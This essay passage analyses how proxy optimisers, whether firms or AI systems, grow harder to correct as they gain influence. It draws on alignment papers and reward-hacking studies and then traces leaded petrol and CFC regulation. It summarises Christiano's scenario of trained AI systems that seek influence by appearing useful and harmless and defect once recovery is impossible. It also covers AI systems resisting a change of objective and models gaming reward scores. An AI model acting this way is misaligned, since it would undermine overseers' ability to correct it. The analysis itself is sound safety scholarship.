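# How a proxy optimiser gains influence while it is still useful

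## What a proxy optimiser is, and why correcting one becomes more expensive

A proxy optimiser is a firm, institution or AI system that keeps improving its score on a measurable target, called its proxy objective, which stands in for what people want. For example, test scores stand in for education, citation counts for good research, and gross domestic product for welfare. The principal is the person, public or institution the optimiser acts for.

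People use proxies because the real thing is hard to measure, and they often work. A school that starts to track reading scores may well teach more children to read. The beneficial phase is the period in which a rising score also leaves the principal (whoever the optimiser acts for) better off. It can end because effort put into the score is taken from other work. Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, describes this problem: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

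Goodhart's law is about the measure, but the optimiser also changes while the measure is still good. Success brings it money, market share, political access and people who depend on it, which together make up its influence. Correction means changing the optimiser's objective, restricting it or removing it, and the correction cost is everything the principal loses or must spend in doing so. If influence grows during the beneficial phase, and the correction cost grows with influence, then that cost is already high when harm first gives the principal a reason to correct the optimiser.

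Economists and political scientists have names for some of the ways in which correction becomes harder. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's actions turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. An institution is too big to fail when it is so large or interconnected that people expect a government to rescue it from collapse. A switching cost is what a user must give up or pay to change suppliers or products.

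### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, uses a small mathematical model to show how a beneficial phase can end without anyone changing their behaviour. In the model, a human can change the world only through a robot. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the human prefers more of each if the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot raise every attribute for ever, and each attribute has a minimum value. The human cannot write down the whole list, so the robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world little by little, towards the highest proxy score that the resource limit allows. The results follow without the robot having any ill will towards the human.

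By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits has dropped to its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could raise its score by cutting that attribute a little and using the freed resources for one that the proxy counts, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this alone need not be bad, because the omitted attributes may matter little or have high floors.

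Theorem 2 gives the condition under which harm is certain. For every level of utility, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that are at least that good must be compact. Compact here means closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or falls below the chosen level. Under this condition, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility to the chosen level or below, provided that the lower bound on some omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if compactness fails, there is some incomplete proxy, and some route for the robot, for which utility keeps returning above a given level.

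The compactness condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility the human gains when a little more of the scarce resource goes into it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the condition holds, given some technical assumptions about how attributes add up. Past some point, another unit of an attribute that the proxy counts is worth less to the human than what the robot gives up to get it.

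Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes some effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

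In a simplified version, let A and B both equal a, and let C and D both equal c, which can't go below zero. The system uses all its resources, so a² + c² = 50. It starts at a = 1 and c = 7, which is roughly a chronological feed that is varied and pleasant but earns little. Utility is 16 and the proxy score is 2. As the system optimises, utility rises to 20 at a = 5, where all four attributes are equal, then falls to 16 at a = 7 and to 14.1 when c reaches zero. The proxy score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

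The turn comes because each further unit of a reduces c by more than the last. At the start, one more unit of a reduces c by about a seventh of a unit, which is a good trade. At a = 5 the trade is one for one, and at a = 7 each further unit of a reduces c by about seven units. The proxy score doesn't include c, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress before and after the peak.

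### Putting a price on correction

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human can switch the robot off at no cost. The cost added here to their example is invented to illustrate a mechanism, and its numbers are not estimated from any case. Suppose that correction costs k times the proxy gain since the start, or k × (2a − 2). The proxy gain is a rough stand-in for influence, because each point of score has brought in revenue, staff, users and contracts that somebody will lose or defend. No correction is needed before a = 5. After that, one correction returns the system to a = 5 and a utility of 20, and keeps it there.

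| a | Proxy score | Utility | Loss per period, against 20 | Cost if k = 0.3 | Cost if k = 0.5 | Periods to repay the cost if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 6 | 18.8 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | never |
| 5.5 | 11 | 19.9 | 0.11 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 40 |
| 6 | 12 | 19.5 | 0.52 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| 6.5 | 13 | 18.6 | 1.43 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
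| 7 | 14 | 16 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 7.07 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 5.86 | 3.6 | 6.07 | 1.04 |

If k = 0.3, a principal who corrects the system only when one period's improvement covers the cost waits until a is about 6.96. By then utility has fallen to 16.4, and roughly nine-tenths of what the system had added since the start is gone. If k = 0.5, the principal never acts, because even at the end one period's improvement is 5.86 and the cost is 6.07. The principal then gives up 5.86 in every later period to avoid a one-time cost of 6.07, which looks sensible within one budget year but absurd over a decade.

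If the principal instead counts ten periods of improvement, with k = 0.5, correction becomes worthwhile near a = 6, when utility is still about 19.5. Only the horizon has changed from the previous case. A minister facing an election or a manager with a quarterly target may therefore leave a harmful system in place without having been bribed, deceived or captured.

The last column of the table also counts against the argument, because harm grows faster than the cost in this illustration. The case for correction therefore gets stronger over time, and a principal with a horizon of two periods would act before the end. That result assumes that the cost rises in a straight line. If influence compounds, for instance because a firm with more users can also buy more political access, the cost may outpace the harm for a while, and the principal could have a chance to correct the system at low cost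 and then lose it. If the cost hardly rises, because a good substitute exists, correction is easy however successful the optimiser has been. The outcome depends on k, which differs from case to case.

Some theory supports the idea that correcting an agent costs more the better it has done. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) draws on the economics of contracts that fail to cover every circumstance. When the parties discover that the agreed action is the wrong one, the principal usually has to pay the agent to accept new terms, and the old contract is the starting point for bargaining. An agent that is doing very well under the old terms therefore needs more compensation to give them up.

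### The remedy, and what it takes for granted

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose to solve this by replacing the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the human looks at the state of the world, builds a new proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and lets the robot run for a short while. They prove that this yields steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too fast for the human to react. Without the assumption about waste, the guarantee no longer holds, because a robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The safest course is then to turn it off immediately.

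In the recommendation example, the procedure picks A + B as the right proxy at the start, because revenue and engagement are scarce then, while diversity and well-being are plentiful. The designers' choice was correct until a = 5, at which point they needed to stop optimising or change the objective.

The scheme assumes that the human can still correct the robot's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this "the preservation of interactivity" and give as an example that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to adjust its objective. A robot might hinder adjustment by resisting. But interactivity also fails when the human would lose too much by adjusting the objective, even if the off switch works.

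In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming paper on the same model, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that choosing the most sensitive attributes requires measuring all of them, and if people could do that they would hardly need proxies. He prefers a more modest rule he calls "chill optimization", which is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and try to build a better one. The principal then only needs to know whether life is getting better or worse. Neth concedes that even this can be hard, because the effects may come late and something unrelated may have caused the decline.

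The British scholar David Collingridge had described the same problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and later writers call it Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to say what needs changing. By the time the harms are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and of people's habits, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the recommendation example, a critic at a = 3 would have only a forecast to cite, because utility has not yet declined. At a = 5.5 utility has declined by about half of one per cent, too little for any survey of community well-being to detect, and with k = 0.5 the cost of correction has already reached 4.5.

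In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) applies similar reasoning to a whole society. Part I distinguishes goals that people can measure quickly from goals they cannot. Persuading someone is much easier to measure than helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crime is much easier to measure than preventing crime. Trial and error works well on goals with quick feedback, and machine learning permits it on an enormous scale. Christiano therefore expects AI to widen the gap between progress on measurable goals and progress on the rest. He expects companies to use it to raise profits, police forces to lower complaints, and legislators to appear to be solving problems.

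In Christiano's account, people cope for a while by noticing when a proxy goes wrong, improving it, and forbidding the worst abuses. As the system becomes more complicated, the repairs become too difficult for human reasoning, and people hand them over to further trial and error, which again pursues something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of optimisers together resist a large attempt at reform. He doubts there will be a recognisable moment when things went wrong. People really will be getting richer for part of the time, and a country that slows down alone will fall behind economically and militarily.

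This is a scenario with no data behind it, and its weakest step is from "correction is hard" to "correction never comes". Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, tried to fill that gap by listing mechanisms that might make the outcome permanent. Whoever gives up the proxy first loses ground to competitors. People who profit from it lobby regulators. Honest observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and all the figures support the defenders because the systems have been improving those figures. People come to depend on the systems and lose the skills that would replace them. The systems may also work against a change of objective. Clarke found historical precedents for each mechanism but described them as far from decisive evidence.

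The illustration has a single principal, so it leaves out his point about competition. If a police chief abandoned a prediction tool because he suspected it was unfair, the rise in reported crime would go on his own record, while other people would get the benefit. Splitting the principal into many parties can block a correction that would leave them better off as a group, and a longer horizon does not help with that.

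### Influence without ambition

Part II of Christiano's essay describes something close to a plot to gain influence. Training searches through huge numbers of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because good performance is an effective way to gain more influence. Early on, such a system would gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. It might stop behaving well later, when people could no longer recover from its failure. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

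Correcting a proxy optimiser becomes harder even without any of that, provided its usefulness gives it influence. Clarke's discussion of the agricultural revolution illustrates this clearly because it involves no schemer. On one contested reading of the archaeological evidence, farming made the average life worse for thousands of years, through malnutrition, epidemics and hard labour. It also fed more people per acre. After some generations of farming, a community had too many people to support by hunting and gathering, and had probably lost some of the necessary skills, so going back would have meant famine.

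Firms lobby deliberately, but the money and access that make lobbying effective come largely from having sold something people wanted, and customers depend on a firm whether or not it exploits that dependence. Deliberately pursuing influence makes an optimiser even harder to correct. During the beneficial phase, however, this pursuit is nearly impossible to distinguish from good service, since both consist of being useful. It is therefore safer to rely on an argument that does not require knowing the optimiser's motives.

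### Whether benefit has to come first

The rise and then fall in utility described so far is common but not universal. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the floors under the omitted attributes are low enough, which they may not be. Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where true utility is x + y and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. If both goods start at 3, optimising the proxy lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 and leaves no beauty. If both start at 2, it raises utility from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero and the gain in happiness outweighs the loss of beauty. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies plainly fail in such worlds too.

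He suggests a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Proxy optimisation then eventually leaves the principal worse off than at the start. Most things people care about probably fit this description; few would accept a town with no clean water for any number of clicks. But Actual Balance can hold even if the decline begins on the first day, so it guarantees an eventual loss but not an initial gain.

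Research on language models has found the same variety. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then optimise the language model against its scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple way of doing this called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation, but it also makes it more likely that the winning answer's score overstates its quality, much as the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the item. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of such methods, as optimisation gets stronger, true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Their title for the theorem, "Inevitability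 of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because the theorem allows quality to rise throughout.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case of an imperfect proxy that does no damage, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the answers are still ranked correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is always the best one. Whether a proxy's errors do damage depends on whether they fall on the answers that optimisation favours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real target.

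At the other extreme, some proxies never help. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal-sounding language. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero.

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is more pessimistic. It treats the divergence of proxy and true reward as a structural instability that persists whether developers use reinforcement learning, train directly on preferences or select among finished answers. Finding it under such different methods is good evidence that the problem lies in the proxies rather than in one faulty algorithm. This evidence does not establish the shape of the curve, since the gap between score and quality can widen while quality is rising, flat or falling.

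Where a beneficial phase does exist, its length seems to depend on how much the proxy's makers know about the principal's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K measures how far optimisation may move the model from its original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons between answers used to build the proxy, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, more optimisation raises the ceiling. Once K is larger, more optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, developers must roughly square the number of relevant comparisons to double the safe amount of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues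 report that their formula fits experiments closely, although the "true" preferences in those experiments were the scores of a larger AI model, which may be more consistent than human preferences.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a compatible result for capability. In their model, an agent with a fixed objective about outcomes produces catastrophe once it is capable enough, but limiting its capability to the right degree yields valuable results. They add that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign and designers could typically fix them by modifying the objective. This is reassuring evidence about the past, but few people depended on those systems when designers fixed them.

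Despite these objections, the argument that proxy optimisers become harder to correct still holds for those that are useful long enough to become hard to remove. A proxy that always helps needs no correction, and one that visibly harms from the start will win few supporters and be easy to remove. But an optimiser may also gain influence without ever being useful, because influence depends on perceived usefulness, which people often judge by the score. A company selling the legal model from *Better Call Reward* could have shown customers a chart that went up all year. Wahi cites a similar commercial case, in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rated highly, while the system became no more precise at finding defects.

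### How far firms and AI systems are alike

The term "proxy optimiser" covers both companies and software, and the comparison between them holds better in some respects than in others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward given to an AI system and the contract given to a worker are incomplete for the same reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, covering more of them takes effort, and some of what matters cannot be verified. They also apply to AI a well-known result about workers with several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task and pays generously for it, the others suffer, and the employer may do better with a weaker incentive. The recommendation system that trades well-being for revenue behaves like such a worker.

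Contracts and reward functions differ in what fills their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a standard example from AI safety in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts, customs and conscience add terms that nobody wrote into the contract. These terms also apply to the people who make up a company, and the company itself can be sued. An AI system has no salary to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think external penalties of this kind are difficult to transfer to it.

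The firm's advantage in this comparison is limited, because the unwritten terms restrain a company only while courts and regulators apply them, and an influential company can work to weaken them.

Human institutions may also be easier to inspect than AI systems. Clarke's example is CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and judge their officers. It seems to have made cities safer at first, and later encouraged officers to leave crimes unrecorded. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real drop was nearer 40%. Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they deserve some caution, but the discrepancy came out because people inside the institution talked. In the essay's comments, the researcher Rohin Shah disputed the lesson for AI. He argued that a machine-learning system is more open to inspection than a human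 brain, so replacing individual employees need not make an institution more opaque, though replacing a whole institution with one system might. Another commenter answered that it is still easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because one can ask the editor.

Neth notes that AI developers apply a great deal of optimisation pressure in training, which makes proxy failure more likely, and that a single system may serve much of the world, which makes such failure more harmful. But a developer can retrain or withdraw a model centrally, without closing factories or moving customers' savings, so the technical part of a correction may be fairly easy.

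Finally, an AI model ordinarily owns nothing. The company that sells it collects the revenue, uses it to pay lobbyists, and holds the contracts with governments. Users depend on the model itself, but the company has most of the other influence, so a principal who wants to correct the model will usually have to deal with the company as well.

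## Leaded petrol and CFCs: one corrected slowly, the other quickly

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), led the teams that developed leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the chemical company DuPont helped to make both. Tetraethyl lead, which went on sale as a petrol additive in 1923, stopped car engines from knocking. CFCs, which Midgley's team developed in 1928 for GM's refrigerator business, did not burn or poison people when a refrigerator leaked. Scientists later found that lead from car exhausts harms children's brains and that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light.

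Scientists warned about lead in petrol before it went on sale, yet the US federal government did not limit it until 1973. Nobody warned about CFCs until 1974, after more than forty years of use, but governments signed a treaty to limit them in 1987. Both products had the same inventor and shared one of their main manufacturers, so the character of the people involved probably does not explain the difference in speed.

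In both cases the proxy was sales, and the product solved a problem its buyers could notice. Drivers could hear an engine knock, and families could smell a refrigerator leaking ammonia. They could not detect lead in a child's blood or ozone loss twenty kilometres up, so those harms had no effect on sales.

### What the buyers gained

Knock occurs when part of the fuel in a cylinder explodes by itself instead of burning smoothly outwards from the spark. It wastes power and stops engineers from raising the engine's compression, which would get more work out of each gallon. A penny's worth of tetraethyl lead was enough to treat a gallon, according to *ETHYL*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive. In 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market with it and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

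Leaded petrol was clearly better than untreated petrol, but it is doubtful that lead was better than other ways of stopping knock. Kovarik's archival work shows that GM's researchers had studied ethyl alcohol since 1916, and that Midgley called it the fuel of the future in an internal memo. A blend with 10 to 20% alcohol worked as well as lead. The Ford Motor Company reported in 1925 that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of 10% blend would have cost one or two cents and replaced some of the petrol.

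Ford was GM's rival, so its figure may be too favourable. Supply was also a real difficulty, because Midgley's target implied sales of 1.2 billion gallons a year, which would have needed 120 million gallons of alcohol at a 10% blend. But GM also had a commercial reason to prefer lead. Mother Jones' *How Did Lead Get Into Our Gasoline Anyway?* (2013) quotes the journalist Jamie Lincoln Kitman, who wrote that GM could not control the supply of alcohol as it could that of lead. The Ethyl Corporation, which GM set up with its partners in 1924, owned the patents on using tetraethyl lead in petrol.

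CFCs had a stronger claim than leaded petrol to be the best product available. Early refrigerators used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and leaks killed people. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the new gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, which showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers soon used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents as well. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to breathe but also lets them survive long enough to reach the upper atmosphere.

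### The warnings of 1922 to 1926

*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reconstructs the early dispute over lead from government correspondence. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that leaded petrol could be "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to collect near the ground on busy streets. One official wanted the Service to run experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry's own data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the Service, asked DuPont's chairman about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had collected any experimental data.

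GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to investigate. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation asked for the right to approve them, and the Bureau agreed. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters to one another, because it might prejudice newspaper readers if a letter leaked.

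In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died within days, and another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Counts differ, but Kovarik's figures for Bayway and the GM and DuPont plants total at least 19 deaths. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. At a press conference Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead to show that it was safe, though he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released its findings that leaded petrol posed no danger to the public.

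The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an apparent "gift of God" and argued that the country's industrial future depended on better motor fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

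Ethyl suspended sales that month, and the Surgeon General appointed seven medical and scientific experts, who had about seven months to do their work. They compared 252 men, among them drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol and others who did not. In January 1926 they reported that there were at present "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that suitable regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. But they added that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. Sales resumed in June 1926, and Congress never funded the research.

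Leaded petrol is a poor example of Collingridge's dilemma, because experts had identified the danger, if not its size, while it was still easy to correct. Motorists had been buying the fuel for little more than two years, and the country then managed without it for about a year. Its makers, GM, DuPont and Standard Oil, already had plenty of influence from cars, chemicals and oil, and they could use it to defend a product that had hardly any users.

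### Capture theory and the Kettering Laboratory

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. An industry wants things that only the state can provide, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products and fixed prices. In return, it offers politicians votes and money. The public could in principle offer more, but each citizen loses only a little and would have to spend time learning about the issue, while a few firms may each have millions at stake. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned more lorries and where road competition was less of a threat to railways.

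Leaded petrol fits only part of this account. Its makers wanted no regulation at all, and no federal law at the time gave the Public Health Service authority over the sale of tetraethyl lead. Later writers have described how industries can also capture agencies through information. An agency that does no research of its own depends on what the industry tells it, so its officials may honestly reach the industry's conclusion without a bribe or the promise of a job.

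That possibility makes capture hard to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that scholars diagnose it too easily. An agency and an industry may agree because the industry has distorted the agency's judgement, or because both have looked at the same facts. Carpenter and Moss expect anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens or prevents rules rather than using them to keep competitors out.

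GM hired Robert Kehoe in 1924, four years after he qualified as a doctor, to study the hazards at its tetraethyl lead plants. He later became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and head of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for him, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university (Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*).

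At the 1925 conference Kehoe promised that distribution would stop at once if anyone showed that leaded petrol was an actual hazard, but he said that opinion was no reason to discard something so useful. His promise let sales continue while the evidence came in, and the company that stood to lose from the evidence soon employed most of the people collecting it. Nriagu points out that the makers gained whether or not lead was harmful, because they could keep selling it until somebody proved that it was.

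Kehoe's experiments led him to a theory that made proof even harder. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months, sometimes years, and found that their bodies eventually got rid of about as much as they took in. He concluded from this, and from the lead he found in ordinary people, that some lead in the body was natural and did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. American health authorities now follow up any child with more than 3.5. For decades his laboratory had almost no competition, and Kehoe described it as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

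Carpenter and Moss's test gives different results for two decisions from 1926. The decision not to ban leaded petrol could well have been honest. Rosner and Markowitz report that most public health experts at the conference thought a ban needed proof of harm, and the president of the American Public Health Association said there was no such proof. One member of the expert committee, David Edsall of Harvard, had publicly criticised the Bureau of Mines report, so the committee was not made up entirely of industry loyalists.

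But the industry did influence this decision. The committee's estimate of exposure relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which had concluded that 70% of the lead stayed inside the engine. That could be true only of an engine that had not run for long, and Kovarik believes the chemist responsible must have known this. Emery Hayhurst, a health official in Ohio, secretly consulted for Ethyl while writing an unsigned editorial in its favour for the *American Journal of Public Health*. But he seems to have believed what Ethyl was paying him to advise, because he also wrote in a private letter to an official at the Bureau of Mines that human progress could not go on if society refused every such hazard.

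The case for capture is much stronger for the Public Health Service's decision to leave further research to the industry. The committee had said that the public interest required publicly funded research, and the conference had asked for the same, so the decision can be judged without hindsight. Kehoe, who worked for Ethyl, argued that the industry should pay for any further studies. Leaving the research to the industry gave Ethyl control over the evidence that might one day end its business.

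The Service might have given up the research anyway to save money. In 1922, before GM hired Kehoe, an official had already suggested relying on industry data. Nriagu's quotation from Kehoe also omits a phrase, included in Rosner and Markowitz, saying that the Service should supervise the industry's studies. In practice the industry ran them with little interference. Later events make an innocent explanation less likely. When the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in children with lead poisoning in 1943, lead industry officials offered him research money and, after he refused it, threatened to sue him.

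Kehoe may have been sincere, but the test concerns the industry's intentions. Ethyl benefited more from a sincere scientist with a generous budget than it would have from a dishonest one.

### How the United States removed lead

The first effective challenge came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, water and his own hair kept contaminating the samples, so he developed much cleaner methods. In 1965 he estimated that Americans typically carried at least 100 times as much lead as they would without pollution. This undermined Kehoe's theory, which treated the levels in ordinary people as natural. Because ordinary Americans were already heavily contaminated, comparing a worker with them could show only whether the worker had more lead than usual.

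Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article before publication and thought it was wrong, but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. The two men gave opposing evidence to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding, and members of the institute's board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. Patterson found other support and confirmed his results with samples of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment.

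Meanwhile, GM's interests had changed. It sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, by which time it had been working on catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, for at least four years. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of 90% in several pollutants, and GM thought converters were the best way to achieve them. Lead ruins the platinum surfaces inside a converter, so GM, which had put lead into petrol, now needed unleaded petrol.

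In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of petrol from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.5 in 1979. Ethyl sued, and a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in 1974 as arbitrary. The full court reversed that decision in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) and held that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. Since 1925 the public had had to show that lead was dangerous before anyone would stop selling it, and the ruling ended that arrangement in law.

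New cars with converters needed unleaded petrol, but older cars did not, and leaded petrol still made up 40% of sales in 1985. The EPA cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. To make this cheaper, it gave credits to refineries that used less lead than the limit. They could sell the credits to other refineries or save them for later. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimate that trading and saving credits cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules that allowed neither. They also found that saved credits helped the programme meet its goals sooner.

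In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead rules that was expected to weaken them. Loeb describes in *Leading the Charge* how many refiners who had long opposed regulation now opposed deregulation. Those that had already paid to produce unleaded petrol probably did not want competitors to avoid the same expense. The EPA tightened the rules in October 1982.

A US federal ban on the last leaded petrol for road use took effect in 1996, but 117 countries were still using the fuel in 2002, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). That year, UNEP and its partners began a campaign against it. They helped with refinery improvements and overcame resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

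### How much harm lead did

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. The estimated average loss was 2.6 points per person, and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970.

McFarland and colleagues began with blood tests from national surveys of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No comparable national tests exist for earlier years, so they measured how closely blood lead followed petrol use from 1976 to 1993, then used records of petrol sales to estimate children's blood lead back to 1940. They sorted each year's children into seven bands of exposure and gave each band an IQ loss based on earlier studies from several countries. They then multiplied each loss by the number of people affected and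 added up the results.

The total includes lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol, though petrol was the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. For anyone born before 1976, it depends on the assumption that blood lead rose with leaded petrol use in the same way that it later fell. Evidence from other countries supports that assumption. In some respects the figure is probably too low, because it omits everyone born before 1940 and everyone who had died by 2015, and because a single blood test can miss years of exposure.

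An average loss of 2.6 points is too small for any parent or teacher to notice in one child. Scientists could detect it only by comparing thousands of children, and for decades nobody had both the money and the independence to try.

### CFCs: from a calculation to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in the journal *Nature*. They had asked where CFCs go. Rain does not wash them out and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

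$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland had laboratory chemistry and a calculation, but no measurements showing that the ozone layer was thinning.

The industry called the theory speculative. In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. Kehoe had made nearly the same promise on Ethyl's behalf fifty years earlier. But DuPont did not control the research. The US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory in 1976, and government agencies, especially NASA, paid for much of the work that followed.

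In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. This was easy because manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper, or to pumps and roll-ons. But other uses kept growing, and correction stalled. The National Academy of Sciences' estimates of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2 and 4% in 1984. DuPont had shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the replacements would have cost more.

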